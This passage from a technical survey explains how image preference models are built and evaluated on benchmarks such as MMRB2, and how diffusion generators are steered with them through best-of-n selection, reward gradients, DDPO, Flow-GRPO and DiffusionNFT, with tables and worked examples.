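Δ_ref is the gap between the two images' scores in Gemini's example, and Δ_pred is the gap in RubricRM's answer. The factor φ is 1 if the same image scores higher in both, 0.6 if exactly one gap is zero, and 0.1 if a different image scores higher in each. The total reward is the weighted sum over the criteria.

| RubricRM's gap | b | φ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
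| 2 points for the first image | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 point for the first image | 0.88 | 1 | 0.88 |
| No gap | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 1 point for the second image | 0.63 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

This gives more guidance than rewarding only the final verdict, but most of the improvement came from imitation. The underlying 9-billion-parameter model scored 66.9% on MMRB2, rising to 70.3% after imitation and 72.0% after reinforcement learning. Gemini 3.1 Pro itself scored 74.4%.

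Gemini had the human choice as input when it wrote the example rubrics, so its criteria could justify that choice without having motivated the people who made it. Kan and colleagues warn against reading the rubrics as guaranteed causal explanations.

*RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces human comparisons with criteria that OpenAI's o4-mini writes and checks. The model reads the prompt and proposes criteria several times, with the suggested topics in a different order each time to avoid favouring those at the top. It then picks the ten most important criteria and checks each image against them. The reward is the share that the image satisfies. Ten people reviewed 1,000 criteria for 100 prompts and found that 98.1% fitted the prompt. They agreed with o4-mini's verdicts 94.8% of the time.

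The method suits requirements that the prompt states, but it can't learn unstated preferences that o4-mini's judgments don't reflect. It also inherits o4-mini's visual errors, such as miscounting overlapping zebras and entangled bicycles, especially in low-quality images. When Feng, Li and colleagues used the reward to train a stronger generator, its accuracy at counting objects rose from 46% to 61%. A much weaker generator stayed at about 25%, which they attribute to o4-mini's errors.

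### Scorers that use the generator's own features

In text, the preference model and the generator often start from the same language model. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DiT-Reward*, brought this arrangement to images by turning the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large into a preference model. They argue that a generator must already represent visual quality, composition and the match with the prompt to make a good picture.

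Like most current generators, this one doesn't work on pixels. It removes noise from a latent, a compressed version of the image, and a separate decoder turns the finished latent into a picture. To score an image, DiT-Reward first converts it to a latent z₀ and mixes in a trace of noise ε:

z = 0.995 · z₀ + 0.005 · ε.

The noise makes the input resemble the generator's training inputs without visibly changing the picture. The latent and the prompt then pass through the generator's 38 layers. The software averages the internal features from each of four of these layers over all positions in the image, then feeds the result to a small network that outputs a score. Training uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and the same mixture of data as HPSv3.

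DiT-Reward reached 77.6% on the HPDv3 test, slightly more than HPSv3. A second experiment, in which Yang and colleagues froze the generator and trained only the small network on top, gives better evidence for the idea itself. Accuracy was still 72.3%, so much of the information needed to predict people's choices was present before the generator was trained on any comparisons. It was easiest to extract from the middle and later layers. The frozen version reached only 57.5% on ImageReward's test images, compared with 67.0% after full training, so the features are not always sufficient.

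DiT-Reward scores images that are almost finished. Scoring them earlier would be useful, because a score for the final image doesn't show which of the many denoising steps went wrong. CLIP and vision-language models are poorly suited to scoring unfinished images because they were trained on clear ones. They need a decoded image, and a half-finished latent decodes into something blurry or distorted. A generator is trained on latents at every noise level, and to remove the noise well, it has to predict the final layout and content early on.

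*Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (Feng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) adds a few extra vectors, called registers, that collect information from the features of a frozen generator as the latent passes through its layers. The registers read these features without changing them, so the generator produces the same images as before. A small network then turns the registers into a preference score.

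The researchers take two finished images for a prompt, add the same pattern and amount of noise to both, and train the registers to predict which clean image is better. The loss allows for more uncertainty at higher noise levels. It uses Thurstone's model, a relative of Bradley–Terry, in which the first image wins with probability Φ((r₁ − r₂)/s). Here r₁ and r₂ are the two images' scores, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and s is the assumed spread. A score difference of 0.8 means a 79% chance of winning if s is 1, and 66% if s is 2. With 80% noise in the mixture, the registers predicted the better image more accurately than the other latent-based models in the comparison.

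The labels for this training came from existing preference models for finished images, not directly from people. The registers can predict preferences earlier than those models can, but they also learn those models' errors.

### Judging edits

When a user asks for a change to an existing picture, the preference model also has to check that everything else stayed the same, so it needs the original image, the instruction and the edited image. *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) feeds all three to a vision-language model that outputs two normal distributions, one for visual quality and one for instruction following. Instruction following includes making no changes that the user didn't request. Annotators agreed more on instruction following (0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than on visual quality (0.60), which supports modelling them separately.

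The researchers tried combining the two means by adding them, averaging them or taking the lower one. An edit with means of 3.5 and 1.5 beats one with 2.4 and 2.4 if the means are averaged, but loses if only the lower mean counts. Taking the lower one prevents a beautiful picture from making up for an ignored instruction. If two edits tied overall but each was better on one quality, the researchers used the pair twice with opposite labels. They say this teaches the model about trade-offs. But when the loss depends only on the combined scores, two opposite labels have the same effect as PickScore's target of one half.

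EditScore judges image edits by generating text, and its developers also published a test that scores faithfulness to the original image separately from following the instruction. Kan and colleagues ran 12 models on this test, and all of them did worse on faithfulness, usually by more than ten points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 71.6% on faithfulness and 87.7% on following the instruction. Models may miss unwanted changes because these can be small and anywhere in the picture.

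### Cost, transparency and ease of exploitation

More detailed verdicts require more computation. Kao and colleagues estimate how much each design needs to score one image.

| Design | Passes through the network | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based scorer | 1 | 0.15 trillion |
| Scorer on a vision-language model | 1 | 24 trillion |
| AutoRubric-T2I, 20 rules | 20 | 510 trillion |

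Training a generator with AutoRubric-T2I on 10,000 prompts, with four images each, would take 800,000 checks. Its advantage is that it takes few resources to set up, although the paper exaggerates the difference in training time by listing days for CLIP-based scorers, when PickScore took less than an hour. The larger reduction is in human comparisons, since 256 are enough.

Despite its size, DiT-Reward can score an image in 54 milliseconds, compared with 89 for HPSv3, if the generator uses the same latent format. The shared format saves time because there is no need to decode the picture and encode it again. Images from any other source take 154 milliseconds.

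Single-score models are easy to exploit because the score doesn't show which quality raised it. Kao and colleagues trained a generator against HPSv3 and prompted it for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. The generator added a person the prompt didn't mention, and HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score. Their rubric gave the same picture low marks for prompt details and structure. Rubrics have gaps too, because a generator isn't penalized for neglecting a quality that no criterion covers, and it can score higher by exploiting any mistake the judge makes consistently.

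The starting network also affects which flaws a generator exploits. Yang and colleagues trained the same generator against HPSv3 and against DiT-Reward, which had learned from the same comparisons. Prolonged training against HPSv3 led to garish colours and high contrast, while DiT-Reward led to muted colours, out-of-place faces and images that followed the prompt less closely.

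## How well do image preference models predict human choices?

As with text, the usual test of an image preference model is whether it gives the higher score to the output that a person chose. In 2023, Kirstain and colleagues found that PickScore predicted the choices of Pick-a-Pic users with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for their human judges and 56.8% for chance.

Chance is above 50% because of how the researchers scored ties. A prediction earned one point if it matched the user's verdict, half a point if only one of the two was a tie, and nothing if the model picked the wrong image. PickScore predicted a tie when its probabilities for the two images were closer than a threshold, which the researchers chose on separate data. Under these rules, a model with no information does best by always predicting a tie. If 68 of the 500 test comparisons were ties, it would earn 68 + 216 = 284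 points, or exactly 56.8%. An aesthetics predictor, which rates beauty without using the prompt, also got 56.8%, and CLIP without further training got 60.8%.

Kirstain and colleagues called PickScore's result superhuman, but they defined the term narrowly. Their human judges were outsiders who did not know what the user had in mind. PickScore also lacked this information, but unlike the judges, it had been trained on hundreds of thousands of choices by the same community of users. PickScore's lead is also small for a test of 500 comparisons, where each figure has a margin of error of up to four points.

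### Comparing whole generators

Preference models can also rank generators. The main metric for this used to be the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real photographs. An image-recognition network converts both sets into features, and FID compares the features' means and covariances. A lower distance is better. The calculation does not use the prompts.

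Kirstain and colleagues compared FID with human judgment on 100 captions of everyday photographs. They used three generators, each at three settings of the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt influences the image. People ranked the nine images for each caption. PickScore's win rates for the nine configurations correlated at 0.917 with the human win rates. For FID the correlation was −0.900, so people tended to prefer images from configurations with worse FID.

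FID has a strong negative correlation with people's choices, although a measure that ignores the prompt might be expected to have none. The researchers suspect that the guidance scale is the cause, because higher settings tend to produce more vivid images, which people usually prefer but which look less like the reference photographs. The result is good evidence against using FID to choose a guidance scale, but with only nine configurations, it is weaker evidence about using FID to compare different generators.

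A larger test used 14,000 choices by Pick-a-Pic users among images from 45 configurations. Elo ratings based on PickScore correlated at 0.790 with ratings based on the users' choices. The correlation was 0.670 for HPS, the predecessor of HPSv2, 0.492 for ImageReward and 0.313 for CLIP. Ma and colleagues later ranked 11 newer generators and found that the rank correlation with human judgments was 0.94 for HPSv3, 0.87 for HPSv2, 0.81 for PickScore and 0.76 for the aesthetics predictor.

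Ranking generators is easier than predicting single choices because errors tend to cancel out over many prompts. Suppose people prefer generator A's image to generator B's for 60% of prompts, and a preference model predicts each choice correctly 65% of the time. The model would then favour A on an average of 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 53% of prompts. Over 1,000 prompts, it would rank A ahead about 97% of the time. This only works if the errors are random, because a consistent bias, such as one towards vivid colours, would not cancel out.

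### Multimodal RewardBench 2

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (MMRB2; Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of single choices. It has four tasks with 1,000 pairs of answers each, produced by 23 models and agents.

| Task | What the preference model compares |
|---|---|
| Text to image | Two images made from a prompt |
| Image editing | Two edits of the same one to three input images |
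| Interleaved generation | Two sequences of text and images, such as illustrated stories |
| Multimodal reasoning | Two solutions to a problem about images, sometimes with sketches |

For the first three tasks, the researchers first removed easy pairs. Nine general models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5, judged every pair in both orders, giving 18 verdicts per pair. The researchers discarded a pair if at least 90% of its verdicts (17 or more) agreed.

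Three professional annotators then compared the answers in each remaining pair on a seven-point scale, without knowing which models had produced them. The researchers removed pairs if the ratings were more than four points apart, if the average was close to the middle of the scale, or if the majority verdict was a tie. About half of the 5,900 pairs remained.

The reasoning problems have known answers, so the annotators checked individual solutions instead. The preferred solution had the correct answer and reasoning that all three annotators accepted, while the other had a wrong answer or seriously flawed reasoning.

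General models often favour whichever answer comes first. Hu and colleagues therefore had each judge compare every pair in both orders and counted the two verdicts separately, so a judge that always picks the first answer gets 50%. A single-score model scores each answer separately, so its accuracy is the same in either order, as *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) notes.

The table shows how often several models agreed with the human preference.

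| Model | Type | Text to image | Editing | Interleaved | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | General judge | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 | General judge | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General judge | 70.5% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | General judge | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o | General judge | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% |
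| HPSv3 | Trained scorer | 60.2% | – | – | – |
| PickScore | Trained scorer | 58.6% | – | – | – |
| HPSv2 | Trained scorer | 54.7% | – | – | – |
| ImageReward | Trained scorer | 54.0% | – | – | – |

The trained scorers all did worse than GPT-4o, a 2024 model that Hu and colleagues consider no longer suitable for evaluating leading generators. The exception was editing, where the trained scorer EditReward reached 67.2% on single-image edits, slightly above Qwen3-VL-32B (66.4%) but below GPT-5 (74.3%).

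### What the human figure means

The annotators agreed with each other on 95.3% of the text-to-image pairs, about 21 percentage points more often than Gemini 3 Pro agreed with them. But filtering the pairs exaggerated this gap, because the researchers removed those on which the annotators disagreed most or had no clear preference, then measured how often the same annotators agreed on the rest. A new annotator would probably agree with them less often.

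Removing easy pairs lowers the models' scores. Suppose 40% of pairs are easy, and a model is right on 98% of those and 65% of the others. Its accuracy is 78% on the full set and 65% without the easy pairs. Removing disputed pairs partly offsets this, since clear preferences are easier to predict.

The filter may also affect comparisons between models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the nine filtering judges, so they had almost always sided with the majority on the discarded pairs, and were probably right on most of them. Gemini 3 Pro was not part of the filter, so its lead over those two models may be slightly too large. The trained scorers weren't part of it either, but they still scored lower.

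### Where judges make mistakes

About 57% of the benchmark's pairs compare two outputs of the same model. Judges found these harder, as the text-to-image results show.

| Judge | Images from the same generator | Images from different generators |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.4% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.1% | 71.0% |

Two images from the same generator may differ only in details, whereas different generators often differ in overall ability. Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning usually compare several outputs of the same generator, so the lower figures are a better guide to how a judge would perform when used for steering.

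In the reasoning task, judges also favoured solutions that contained images. When one solution had images and the other only text, GPT-5 chose correctly 88.2% of the time if the better solution had images, but only 38.9% if the better solution was text only. The gap was 27.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.9 for Gemini 3 Pro. Text preference models have a similar bias towards long or elaborately formatted answers.

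Having a judge evaluate the same pair repeatedly barely improves its accuracy. Hu and colleagues took a majority vote over nine verdicts from the same judge, which raised the accuracy of the GPT and Gemini models they tried by only 0.8 to 1.2 points and did not improve the Qwen3-VL models. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, from 71.3% to 72.5%. If its errors had been independent across verdicts and equally likely on every pair, nine votes would have raised its accuracy to about 92%. So most of its errors must be consistent, and voting can't correct errors that recur in most of the verdicts.

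### Whether benchmark scores predict better images

Hu and colleagues checked whether judges with higher scores on MMRB2 also choose better outputs. For each of the four tasks, two generating models produced eight answers to every prompt, and seven judges each picked the best through a knockout tournament. Hu and colleagues then scored the winners on a separate benchmark for that task, using its usual measure. The correlation between a judge's MMRB2 score and the quality of its picks was above 0.8 for every task and generating model.

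Best-of-n selection with GPT-5 as the judge raised the image generator FLUX's score on GenAI-Bench, a text-to-image benchmark, from 73% to 79%. The same method raised GPT-4o's accuracy on visual reasoning problems from 32% to 45%. These gains required no training. However, the correlation is imprecise because it is based on seven judges, and RewardBench 2 showed for text that success in best-of-n selection doesn't guarantee success in reinforcement learning.

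### Why the trained scorers fell behind

Hu and colleagues suggest that older scorers do badly because they were trained on images from weaker generators. Ma and colleagues put more of the blame on the encoders, arguing that CLIP and BLIP extract too little information from images and prompts. The table compares the accuracy Ma and colleagues report on four older test sets with accuracy on MMRB2.

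| Scorer | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPD v2 test | HPDv3 test | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% | 54.0% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% | 58.6% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% | 54.7% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% | 60.2% |

HPSv3 is the best test of the encoder explanation because it replaces CLIP with a vision-language model. The CLIP version trained on the same data trailed it by only 3.1 points on HPD v2 but by far more on HPDv3, so the encoder matters more for some images than for others. But HPSv3 also scores almost 17 points lower on MMRB2 than on its own test set, and leads PickScore there by less than two points, so a stronger encoder is not enough to keep scores high across test sets.

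Results on older images support the idea that scorers do best on images like those they were trained on. Kan and colleagues tested scorers and judges on a different benchmark also called GenAI-Bench, which came out in 2024 and contains about 1,700 human comparisons. Because some pairs had wrong images or labels, they also made a verified subset of pairs for which three experts all agreed with the original label.

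| Model | GenAI-Bench (2024) | Verified subset | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricRM, 9 billion parameters | 74.1% | 84.5% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.9% | 84.8% | 74.4% |
| HPSv3 | 70.9% | 81.0% | 60.2% |
| PickScore | 70.0% | 79.2% | 57.6% |
| HPSv2 | 68.8% | 78.1% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.8% | 77.4% | 70.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.8% | 75.3% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 74.2% | 67.5% |

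Even PickScore beat three of the four general judges on the older images, but it trailed all four by about ten points or more on MMRB2. Kao and colleagues found the same reversal with HPSv3. Qwen3-VL-32B beat HPSv3 by about four points on MMRB2, but on comparisons from HPSv3's own dataset it scored only 62.6%, while HPSv3 scored 74.0%.

The age of the images is unlikely to be the whole reason, because HPSv3 learned partly from fairly recent generators, including FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. Its annotators were told to weigh detail, artistry and beauty as well as the match with the prompt, whereas MMRB2's demanding prompts test the position of objects, their attributes and the accuracy of written text. A scorer that has learned one group's priorities can fail when another group puts more weight on accuracy. General judges have no such training on a particular dataset, which helps them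 on MMRB2 but hurts them on older collections.

Training on human preferences still helps: it raised RubricRM's MMRB2 score by about five points. Some of this gain may come from material the model had already seen, since RubricRM's training data include examples from EvalMuse-40K, one of the five sources of MMRB2's text-to-image prompts. Hu and colleagues took prompts only from test sets to reduce this risk.

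The newer general judges did not improve on the best earlier result. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.4 scored three points below GPT-5, although the two teams used different instructions for the judges. These tests don't cover the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

Researchers already use such judges to evaluate generators, and the choice of judge can change the conclusion. Ban, Hsu and colleagues used MMRB2's instructions to compare versions of FLUX.2-dev with the original. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the version trained with their own preference model won 66.0% of comparisons and the version trained with PickScore won 62.6%. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, their version won 57.2% and the PickScore version won 62.3%.

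### What judges fail to see

An overall accuracy figure doesn't show which features of an image a model judges poorly. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of images overall and on six attributes. General-purpose models from 2024 then judged the same pairs. The best of them, GPT-4o, correlated most closely with people on whether the requested objects were present (0.50), and less closely on anatomy (0.40), visual artefacts (0.35) and style (0.34). For overall quality, PickScore did slightly better than GPT-4o, at 0.50 against 0.46. Only one person judged each pair, so differences in taste probably lowered all these figures.

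The models also differed from people in how the attributes related to overall quality. People's overall ratings correlated strongly with every attribute except the presence of the requested objects, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings correlated strongly with that attribute. A judge can therefore match people's overall choices fairly well while giving the wrong weight to the attributes behind them.

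Parthasarathy and colleagues also tested some of the attributes separately, with questions that people find fairly easy.

| Test | Human judge | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best model trained for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this body anatomically possible? | 78.2% | 51.6% | 52.0% | 57.6% |
| Are the two objects in the stated positions? | 99% | 75.2% | 71.0% | 91.2% |
| Does the image have the stated style? | 79% | 61.8% | 60.4% | 81.8% |

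Training closed most of the gap for positions and all of it for style, but barely helped with anatomy. This is a serious weakness because distorted bodies were by far the most common fault annotators marked in ImageRewardDB.

The anatomy test used computer renderings of a body model, half of them with impossible joint positions. The judges often rejected normal but energetic poses, such as kicking a football. When the researchers had them estimate the joint angles first, the estimates were reasonable, but accuracy was still only 46% for the GPT and Gemini models and 54% for Claude. So the models could describe a pose fairly well but not reliably classify it as possible or impossible. Newer judges may do better, and the renderings are simpler than the images people usually generate.

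## How is an image generator steered by preferences?

Most methods for steering a language model work with the probability of a finished answer. Reinforcement learning raises or lowers that probability, the KL penalty limits how far it can move, and DPO compares it between two models. A language model gives the exact value, but a diffusion model doesn't, because countless paths through the noise can end in the same picture and the picture's probability combines all of them. Zheng, Chen and colleagues explain in *DiffusionNFT* (2025) that researchers can only approximate this probability, and that the approximations either take a lot of computation or give only a bound.

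Another obstacle is that an image takes many steps to generate, but a preference model normally scores only the finished picture. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, for example, takes 40 denoising steps by default. This makes it hard to tell which steps raised or lowered the score, a problem that *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, calls severe. Text generation has a milder version of this problem. InstructGPT's preference model, for example, also scored only complete answers.

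### Choosing among finished images

Best-of-n selection avoids both obstacles because it needs only finished images and a scorer. Kirstain and colleagues tested it on 100 prompts from Pick-a-Pic. Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 generated 100 images per prompt by combining five starting noises with 20 prompt templates. One template left the prompt unchanged, and others added phrases such as "breathtaking" and "award-winning". They used PickScore to select one image for each prompt, and human judges compared it with an image selected by another method.

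| PickScore's choice compared with | Judges who preferred PickScore's choice |
|---|---|
| A random image from the unchanged prompt | 71.4% |
| A random image from a random template | 82.0% |
| CLIP's choice from the same 100 | 71.3% |
| The aesthetics predictor's choice from the same 100 | 85.1% |

With 100 prompts, these figures have a margin of error of several points. The second row suggests that the added phrases made the average image worse, so the improvement came from the selection and not from the templates. CLIP's choices did about as badly against PickScore's as ordinary images did, and the aesthetics predictor's choices did worse. Choosing for beauty alone may therefore be worse than not choosing at all. PickScore balanced aesthetics and prompt match better than either. Its choice had a higher aesthetic score than CLIP's for 68.5% of prompts, and matched the prompt better, by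 CLIP's measure, than the aesthetics predictor's choice for 90.5%.

As with text, selection multiplies the cost of every request, here by 100. The other methods change the generator itself.

### Following the score's gradient

The most direct way to change the generator uses calculus. The denoising steps and most preference models are neural networks, so software can compute how a small change in any of the generator's parameters θ would change the final score. By the chain rule, this is

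∂r/∂θ = (∂r/∂z₀) · (∂z₀/∂θ),

where z₀ is the finished image and r its score. The first factor shows how the score would respond to a change in each value of the image. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 such values. Reinforcement learning gets a single number for the same picture and has to find out by trial and error what would raise it, so the gradient makes training much faster.

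The second factor is harder to compute, because the finished image depends on the parameters through every denoising step. The software must keep each step's intermediate results in memory, and the gradient grows or shrinks as it passes back through the steps. If each of 40 steps multiplied it by 1.2, it would become almost 1,500 times as large. With a factor of 0.8, it would nearly vanish. Zheng and colleagues report that in practice these methods can train only the later steps, where little noise remains.

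Xu and colleagues introduced one such method, ReFL, alongside their ImageReward model. ReFL denoises to a random late step, has the generator predict the finished picture directly from there, and passes the gradient back through that prediction only. DRaFT and AlignProp, also from 2023, can pass the gradient back through more of the steps. A picture's layout forms early, so a method that trains mainly the late steps should change colour and texture more easily than it corrects the number of objects.

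The gradient also makes a flawed scorer easy to exploit, because it points towards whatever change raises the score fastest, even if people would see no improvement. Trial and error can find such flaws too, but only after the generator happens to produce an image that benefits from one. Using the gradient rules out some scorers, such as a program that counts objects or a judge that writes its verdict in words, because they have no usable gradient.

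### Treating each denoising step as a decision

Besides the score, reinforcement learning needs a probability to raise or lower. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) uses the probabilities of individual denoising steps instead of the probability of the whole picture. In a standard diffusion sampler, each step computes a centre and draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a normal distribution around it, so the probability of that step has an exact formula. The method, called DDPO, therefore treats denoising as a series of decisions, in which the situation is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the next image.

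Write z_t for the noisy image at step t and x for the prompt. The generator makes a batch of images, and training changes its parameters in the direction

Σ_t ∇ log p(z_{t−1} | z_t, x) · r(x, z₀),

averaged over the batch. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters. Suppose that for one value in the image the centre is 0.50, the spread is 0.10 and the random draw is 0.60. The slope of the log probability with respect to the centre is (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.10² = 10. A positive reward moves the centre towards 0.60 and a negative one moves it away. Every step on the way to an image gets the same reward, so the useful steps only stand out after many images.

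Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on tasks that are hard to describe in a prompt. When rewarded for images that compress into small files, the generator learned to remove backgrounds and smooth what remained. With the aesthetics predictor as the reward, it shifted from natural-looking animals to artistic drawings of them. DDPO did better on each task than reward-weighted regression, an older method that keeps the ordinary denoising loss and gives high-scoring images more weight.

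Black and colleagues also trained the generator on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". A vision-language model, LLaVA, described each image, and the reward was the similarity between the description and the prompt. The original generator never succeeded with the dolphin, so training on that prompt alone would probably have failed because there would have been no reward to learn from. Training on many animals and activities together improved its results, and the improvement carried over to new prompts such as a duck taking an exam. Nearly all the images also became more like cartoons, although the reward was not designed to favour them. Black and colleagues suggest that such scenes are more common in illustrations, or that LLaVA recognises simple drawings more easily.

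DPOK, developed at the same time, used ImageReward as its scorer and studied a KL penalty. It mostly trained a separate generator for each prompt, which is impractical for a product. DDPO used more prompts, up to 398, but all were about animals. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *DanceGRPO* that both methods became unstable on larger and more varied sets of prompts.

### Comparing images within a group

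Two projects addressed this instability in May 2025, both by adapting GRPO from language models. They were Xue and colleagues' DanceGRPO and the work of Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, 24 in Flow-GRPO, and the preference model scores them all. Each image then gets an advantage,

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

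Here is a group of four.

| Image | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.8 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 22.4 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 22.0 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 21.6 | −1.34 |

Training raises the probability of every step that led to the first two images and lowers it for every step that led to the others. Each update can change a step's probability only by a limited amount.

Subtracting the group's mean suits preference models because it removes the arbitrary constant in Bradley–Terry scores. An easy prompt on which every image scores highly therefore doesn't outweigh a hard one. But dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise in the scorer. If the four scores were 22.04, 22.02, 22.00 and 21.98, the advantages would be unchanged, even though such small differences may be meaningless.

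### Why the sampler has to be random

The newer generators in these projects use flow matching, whose normal sampler is deterministic, so the starting noise determines every later step. GRPO therefore has no convenient step probabilities to adjust, and the only variety comes from the starting noise.

Both teams therefore add randomness to each step without changing the overall mix of images. Let t be the share of noise in the image, which falls from 1 to 0, and let Δ be the size of a step. The new step is

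z_{t−Δ} = z_t − Δ · v − Δ · (g²/2t) · n + g · √Δ · ε.

The first two terms are the ordinary step, in which v is the velocity the generator predicts. The third removes a little more of n, the generator's estimate of the noise in the image. The last adds fresh noise ε, and g sets its strength.

The extra noise removal and the fresh noise should cancel out. For example, an ordinary step from t = 0.5 to t = 0.4 leaves a noise level of 0.40. With g = 0.7, the extra removal lowers this to 0.351, and fresh noise with a strength of 0.221 raises it to √(0.351² + 0.221²) = 0.415. This is slightly above 0.40 because the step is large. A step a quarter of that size gives 0.476, where exact cancellation would give 0.475.

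Liu and colleagues saw this difference in practice. Images from 40 random steps looked the same as those from the deterministic sampler, while images from 10 random steps had shifted colours and blurred details. They trained on the 10-step images anyway, and training ran more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. GRPO depends only on which images in a group are better, and all of them have the same blur. After training, the generator goes back to 40 deterministic steps.

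The amount of noise also affects training. With a weak setting of 0.1, Flow-GRPO learned slowly because the images in a group were too similar. A setting of 0.7 worked best, and much more noise ruined the images, so they earned no reward. DanceGRPO depends even more on the added randomness because it starts all the images in a group from the same noise, and a deterministic sampler would make them identical. Xue and colleagues chose shared noise because different starting noises made training unstable for video.

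Later work tries to use less randomness. *Flow-Factory* (2026) describes MixGRPO as taking random steps at only one or two points and deterministic steps elsewhere, which saves computation. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) presents a version that skips the conversion to a random sampler.

### What the group methods achieved

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on three tasks.

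| Task | Source of the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects with the right number, colour and position (GenEval) | Program with an object detector | 63% | 95% |
| A sign with the requested words | Program that reads the text | 59% | 92% |
| Images people prefer | PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 |

The first two results are the most impressive, but they come from checks by a program rather than a model of human preferences. The gains also carried over to new cases. After training on prompts with two to four objects, the generator got 48% of prompts with five or six objects right, up from 13%.

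The third result is harder to interpret because the generator was trained to raise its PickScore. On PickScore's usual scale, a lead of 1.59 means a predicted 83% chance that a person would choose the new image. Scores from ImageReward, which wasn't used in the training, also rose, from 0.87 to 1.28 on a separate set of prompts. This is only a partial check, because ImageReward was trained on the preferences of people whose tastes are partly similar to those of the people whose preferences trained PickScore.

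The KL penalty used for language models can also be applied to image generators. Since every random step is a normal distribution, the penalty becomes a weighted squared distance between the velocities predicted by the trained generator and the starting model. Liu and colleagues found that the penalty was needed to keep images varied and well made. Xue and colleagues saw little difference without it and left it out.

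DanceGRPO combines several scorers by computing a separate advantage for each and adding up the advantages, so that a scorer with a wide range of scores doesn't dominate. The results for the generator FLUX.1-dev show why this helps. HPSv2.1 is an updated version of HPSv2.

| Version of FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 | CLIP | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.304 | 0.405 | 65.9% |
| Trained with HPSv2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 56.1% |
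| Trained with HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.427 | 68.7% |

Training on HPSv2.1 alone made the generator worse at following prompts and gave its images an unnatural, oily look. Adding CLIP nearly halved the gain in HPSv2.1 but improved everything else. In a test by Xue and colleagues on 240 prompts, human artists preferred images from the trained FLUX to those from the original. This is stronger evidence than any of the automatic scores.

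### Training on the noising process

Flow-GRPO still needs a special random sampler and a record of every step on the way to each image. Zheng and colleagues' DiffusionNFT needs neither, because it returns to the generator's original training task of predicting the velocity for a picture with added noise. The pictures now come from the generator itself, and the training draws it towards the good ones and away from the bad ones.

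For each prompt, the generator makes a group of images. The software converts each score into a number r between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an image of average quality in its group. It then adds noise to the finished image, so that the correct velocity v is known, and computes the loss

r · ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r) · ‖v⁻ − v‖².

Here v⁺ and v⁻ are two mixtures of the old generator's prediction, v_old, and the current one, v_new:

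v⁺ = (1 − β) · v_old + β · v_new

v⁻ = (1 + β) · v_old − β · v_new.

In this formula, β controls how strongly training reacts and is unrelated to the KL penalty. If β is 1, v⁺ is the new prediction, and v⁻ is equally far from the old prediction in the opposite direction. Suppose that for one value in the image, the old prediction is 1.0 and the correct velocity is 1.4.

| Quality of the image (r) | New prediction with the lowest loss |
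|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 1.4 |
| 0.75 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 (average) | 1.0 |
| 0 (worst) | 0.6 |

A good image moves the model's prediction towards that image's velocity, an average one leaves the prediction unchanged, and a bad one moves it the same distance in the opposite direction. The method uses the ordinary training loss, so it doesn't need the probability of an image or of a step. It also works with any sampler. Deterministic samplers gave better results than random ones because the images serve as training data, and noise in them is harmful.

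Without the second half of the loss, which uses the bad images, scores collapsed almost at once. Zheng and colleagues point out that training language models only on their own best answers, by contrast, works fairly well. The method also collapsed when the images always came from the newest generator. The researchers solved this by keeping a separate generator to make the images and updating it gradually to follow the one being trained.

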